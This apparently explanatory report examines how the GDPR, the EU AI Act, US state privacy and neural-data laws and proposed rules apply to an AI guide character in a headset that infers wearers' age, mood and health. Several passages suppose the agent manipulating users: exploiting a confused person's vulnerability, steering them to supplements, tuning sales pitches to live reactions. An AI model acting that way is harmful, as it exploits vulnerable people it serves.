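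Age is ordinary personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should cover software's assessment of a wearer. The wearer could then ask to see the age estimate and have it corrected. A platform might also infer age for a protective reason, such as keeping children out of adult spaces. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has issued principles for such checks. One is that they should not create unnecessary risks, especially with biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *EU data protection board adopts age assurance statement with guiding principles*.

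Mood is not on the GDPR's Article 9 list of sensitive data. A note that someone seems anxious today is ordinary personal data, but a record of anxiety over many visits starts to describe their mental health, which is on the list.

Article 22 of the GDPR also limits some uses of inferences about people by restricting decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone insurance. Recommending a supplement would rarely have such effects.

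### What the wearer would have to agree to

In practice, the company would need the wearer's explicit consent to store the health guess. Accepting the headset's eye-tracking prompt does not give that consent, because the prompt does not mention health. Answering the character's question about forgetfulness does not give it either.

In *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of their positions, privacy regulators from the G7 countries note that makers often bundle consent with general terms or require it before the device will work. They also warn that companies can infer mood and physical health from accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and that users may not realise this. This warning comes from EU documents of 2014 and 2019, so it is older than most of the research on headsets.

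Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless the service that the user asked for strictly needs the information. The G7 compendium notes that smart glasses fall under this rule because they connect to the internet, and the same should be true of headsets. An app could then read the position of the head without asking, since it cannot draw the scene otherwise, but it would need consent to read the motion sensors hundreds of times a second to estimate blood pressure. The rule is therefore one of the few that could separate ordinary telemetry from medical sensing before anyone infers anything from the data.

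### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how companies use them, and it applies to any company that sells a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its bans on a short list of practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and three of them are relevant to the guide character.

#### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Under the EU AI Act, companies may not use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines this term more broadly than the GDPR does, because data about physical or behavioural characteristics can be biometric even if they cannot identify anyone. The guidelines include posture and movement as biometric data.

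The guide character could therefore log a player's anxiety in a game but not a trainee's anxiety during a job training session. Under the guidelines, call centres may likewise track their customers' emotions by voice but not their employees'.

The ban covers emotions such as sadness, anger and embarrassment, but not pain or tiredness, so an employer could use a headset to detect fatigue. The guidelines also allow a school to track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, because the software infers no emotion. The medical exception is narrow and does not allow an employer to monitor staff for burnout.

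#### Sorting people by sensitive traits

A second ban covers AI that categorises individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age or health, so the ban would stop a developer from using gaze to guess a wearer's sexual orientation but not from using movement to guess that they are over 70 and forgetful.

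#### Harmful manipulation

The AI Act also bans using manipulative or deceptive techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This is the only one of the three bans that covers how the character uses its guesses. It applies only if the practice seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Persuading a confused person to stop taking a prescribed drug or to hand over their savings would probably meet that test, but selling them one overpriced jar of pills probably would not.

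Inferences that the Act does not ban can still count as "high-risk", in which case the Act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. The table shows how the rules apply to inferences the agent makes from movement, gaze or voice.

| Guess | Banned | High-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 | Company must tell the wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | No | Probably | Probably |
| Probably has a memory problem | No | Probably | Probably |
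| Anxious | Only at work and in education | Yes | Yes |

"Probably" is needed because the Act covers sorting people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics but doesn't list those characteristics. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty to tell people took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation do not cover inferences an agent draws only from the words of a conversation, because a transcript is not biometric data. This is a large gap for conversational agents. For example, a remark about forgetting appointments is probably better evidence of a memory problem than slow hand movements are, but the rules cover only the movements. The GDPR applies to both.

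#### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It kept the existing bans and added two, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a website that tracks the Act. The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and have applied since 2 December. They don't affect the guide character, but a 16-month delay to the high-risk duties does. Those duties now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Until then, the AI Act allows companies to infer emotions from movement outside work and education as long as they tell people.

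### The October 2026 statement on smart glasses

The EDPB adopted its first joint position on smart glasses, the *Statement on Smart glasses*, on 13 October 2026. It mainly concerns the people around the wearer. Its definition of the glasses includes features such as cameras, speakers, microphones and AI software, but does not mention eye trackers or motion sensors. The risks it describes are mostly hidden recording, microphones picking up background conversations, and face or voice recognition in public.

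The board recommends lights, sounds or phone notifications that make recording obvious. It says makers and app providers must meet their own legal duties and cannot pass them on to the wearer. It also considers it "particularly difficult" for a company to justify training AI on bystanders' data as a legitimate interest, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. The board describes its statement as preliminary, and the statement binds no particular company.

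Parts of it are still relevant to the guide character. The board confirms that the GDPR covers any information that glasses process about an identifiable person, including the wearer. A wearer who uses the glasses for purely personal purposes has no GDPR duties, but the maker and the AI provider still do. In the board's example, an AI provider that analyses a camera image to answer the wearer's question is responsible for the data because it decides how and why to process them. A company whose character draws conclusions about the wearer should be in the same position.

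For headsets, the EDPB's statement refers readers to a working paper on extended reality, completed in June 2026 by the Berlin Group, an international group of privacy regulators. Regulators' most detailed advice on telemetry and gaze is therefore likely to come from outside the statement.

### California, Illinois and Washington

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so state laws apply. The table summarises three that are in force.

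| Law | Movement and gaze | Guess about health | Guesses about age and mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Covered if linkable to a person or household | Covered, as sensitive information | Covered, as inferences |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Mostly not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | Gait covered if it contains identifying information | Covered, even if inferred from other data | Mood only if it reveals mental health; age alone not covered |

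California's definition of personal information is the broadest of the three. Jarin and colleagues, who based their list of VR attributes on it, count 12 categories, including biometric information and inferences. The law's examples of biometric information include gait patterns that contain identifying information. The inferences category covers conclusions used to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities, so it includes all three of the guide character's guesses.

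The company has modest duties regarding these guesses. It must disclose what it collects, delete information it collected from the wearer on request, and let the wearer stop the sale of their information. It does not need an adult's consent to make the guesses. A wearer can also tell the company to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million, so a small developer may be exempt.

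Inferring a person's age can create a legal duty. In California, a business may not sell the information of someone it knows to be under 16 without opt-in consent, and wilfully disregarding a person's age counts as knowing it. A company whose software has labelled a player as 14 would find it hard to claim that it did not know the player's age. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule protects children under 13, and a 2025 amendment extended it to gait patterns that can be used to recognise a child.

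Illinois, by contrast, has a 2008 law that protects a short list of identifiers: retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The list omits head and controller movements, however well they identify people. Eye tracking is a borderline case, because the tracker films the eye but does not need the iris pattern. Finger and face tracking come closer to being covered, since they measure the shape and position of hands and faces.

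Under the Illinois law, a company must get a written release before collecting an identifier, publish a schedule for destroying it, and delete it no later than three years after the person's last contact. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person count as a single violation. The law would not cover the guide character's three guesses, but it would cover the voiceprint that the company uses to recognise a returning wearer.

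Washington's health data law, in force since March 2024, covers inferences about health most directly. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for example by machine learning, and it counts inferring such information as collecting it. The state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that assigns customers a pregnancy score based on what they buy. The score is health data even if the purchases are not. A memory score based on hand movements should be treated the same way.

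The company would need consent to make such a score unless the wearer had asked for a service that requires it. It would need a signed authorisation to sell the score. Washington residents can also sue under the state's consumer protection law. Unlike California's law, these rules have no minimum revenue, so they would apply to a two-person game studio, but they do not cover people acting as employees.

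### Neural data laws and the MIND Act

Several states have recently passed laws on neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system, but most of their definitions exclude what headsets reveal about mood and effort.

Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but only when a company uses or intends to use the data for identification. California added neural data the same year but excluded anything inferred from non-neural information. Montana's law, in force since October 2025, lists pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples of what it does not cover. Connecticut's version, which took effect in July 2026, covers only measurements of the central nervous system.

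A headset that infers anxiety from pupils and hand movements would therefore fall outside these rules, while one that infers it from brain waves could fall under most of them, even though both inferences could be equally revealing. The wristbands that control some smart glasses detect electrical signals in the forearm, which could count as measuring the peripheral nervous system in California but would not count as central nervous system data in Connecticut.

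The proposed federal Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would cover more kinds of data but have less effect. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced it in September 2025. It would instruct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies should handle neural data and "other related data", which includes signals such as eye-tracking patterns, voice and facial expressions that could reveal someone's mental state. The bill would not itself forbid the guide character's guesses. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

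### Rules on inferences

Gaps in these laws have prompted proposals to regulate inferences instead of sensors. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. Before making a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the company needs it, and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result.

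This would work well for health inferences drawn from movement. A developer would have to report how its model performs on ordinary players, including how many of the people it flags are healthy. For a rare condition, even an accurate test would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, so its results would be hard to defend as a reasonable basis for selling supplements.

The main objection is that "inference" is hard to define. A game that places objects within reach has inferred the player's arm length, and one that slows down for a struggling player has inferred their ability. Few people would want either game to need a legal assessment. Lawmakers can narrow the rule by subject, as Washington does with health, or by setting, as the AI Act does with emotions, but either approach leaves some inferences uncovered.

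A broad definition can also stop a bill from becoming law. In late September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to punish people who use smart glasses to record in places such as changing rooms and clinics. He objected that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad, according to *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026). Inference will be even harder for lawmakers to define than a recording device.

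### Limits on purpose

Another option is to let companies use telemetry to draw the scene and run the game, but not to target advertisements or set prices. The GDPR already limits reuse of data for new purposes, though a company can often satisfy this limit by describing its purposes broadly.

Japan's regulator has taken a stricter reading. The G7 compendium describes the regulator's guidance on advertising screens that film passers-by, estimate their age or gender, and choose an advertisement accordingly. The company must state its purpose clearly enough for people to expect advertisements based on traits extracted from their faces, even if it deletes the images at once. By that standard, a notice for the guide character that "we use movement data to improve your experience" would not be enough.

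A narrower rule could bar an agent from using a wearer's live reactions to adjust a sales pitch, the practice Louis Rosenberg warns about. Regulators would find compliance hard to check from outside, because a character that pauses when someone looks confused may be helping or pressuring that person. Regulators would have to inspect what the developer instructed or trained the agent to achieve.

The G7 compendium also mentions "sticky policies", an idea from the 2014 EU document in which the rules for using data are attached to the data. This suits headsets well because several parties receive the telemetry. It would work only if every recipient obeyed the rules, and a bot built to profile people would ignore them.

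### Bans on keeping telemetry

The simplest proposal is to require companies to delete movement and gaze recordings once they have used them. The 2014 EU document recommended deleting raw data as soon as a company had extracted what it needed, and several countries already forbid collecting data just because it might be useful later.

Deleting recordings protects people much better against being recognized than against having their traits guessed, because only recognition depends on an earlier recording of the same person. The guide character could guess the wearer's age and mood during the conversation, delete every recording and keep the conclusions. A useful ban would also have to cover those conclusions and any model or embedding the company made from the wearer's movements.

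A limit on keeping motion data would need exceptions for uses such as game leaderboards and motion logins. A deletion deadline, like the one in Illinois, could allow these uses without letting companies keep all the data indefinitely.

### Cost and medical uses

Companies argue that Europe's rules are already too demanding. The Commission expects its wider package of changes to digital laws to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to Rijo. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments mainly provided more time. The XR Association, an industry group, wants responsibility shared in a way that allows different business models without overburdening consumers.

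The package would also confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop AI, and would allow leftover sensitive data in training sets. A developer that trained a model on conversations and telemetry from the guide character could benefit from both changes, since wearers' remarks about their health might count as leftover sensitive data. Privacy groups fear that simplification will weaken protection, and noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the version that the member states approved a source of "massive loopholes".

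The cost objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Assessing every high-risk inference takes expert work, which a large headset maker can afford more easily than a small studio. Deleting telemetry on a schedule costs much less, and a studio that never infers anything about people's health would have nothing to assess.

Medical and accessibility uses are a more serious objection, because they depend on the inferences that the rules would restrict. Anjum and Mahmud cite clinical studies in which exposure therapy in VR reduced anxiety disorders. To adjust the frightening scene to the patient's reactions, a therapist needs the headset to detect anxiety. Smart glasses can warn people with poor peripheral vision of hazards. In 2024 the UK's privacy regulator accepted an augmented reality app into its advice programme. The app supports people's memory by reminding them of tasks and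 objects around the house, and a strict ban on keeping data about what the wearer has seen could make it useless.

Existing rules suggest that lawmakers can protect such uses without dropping the restrictions. The AI Act's emotion ban has a medical exception, and Washington's law allows a company to process health data for a service a person requested. In an Italian case decided in May 2026, the airline Emirates had collected health details from passengers who needed assistance. The regulator accepted that this could be lawful, but fined the airline €180,000 for unclear information and for keeping the forms for seven years, longer than the purpose justified.

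The same test would allow a memory aid to record what its user looks at, because the user asked for help remembering, but it would not allow the guide character to keep a memory score for a wearer who came to look around.
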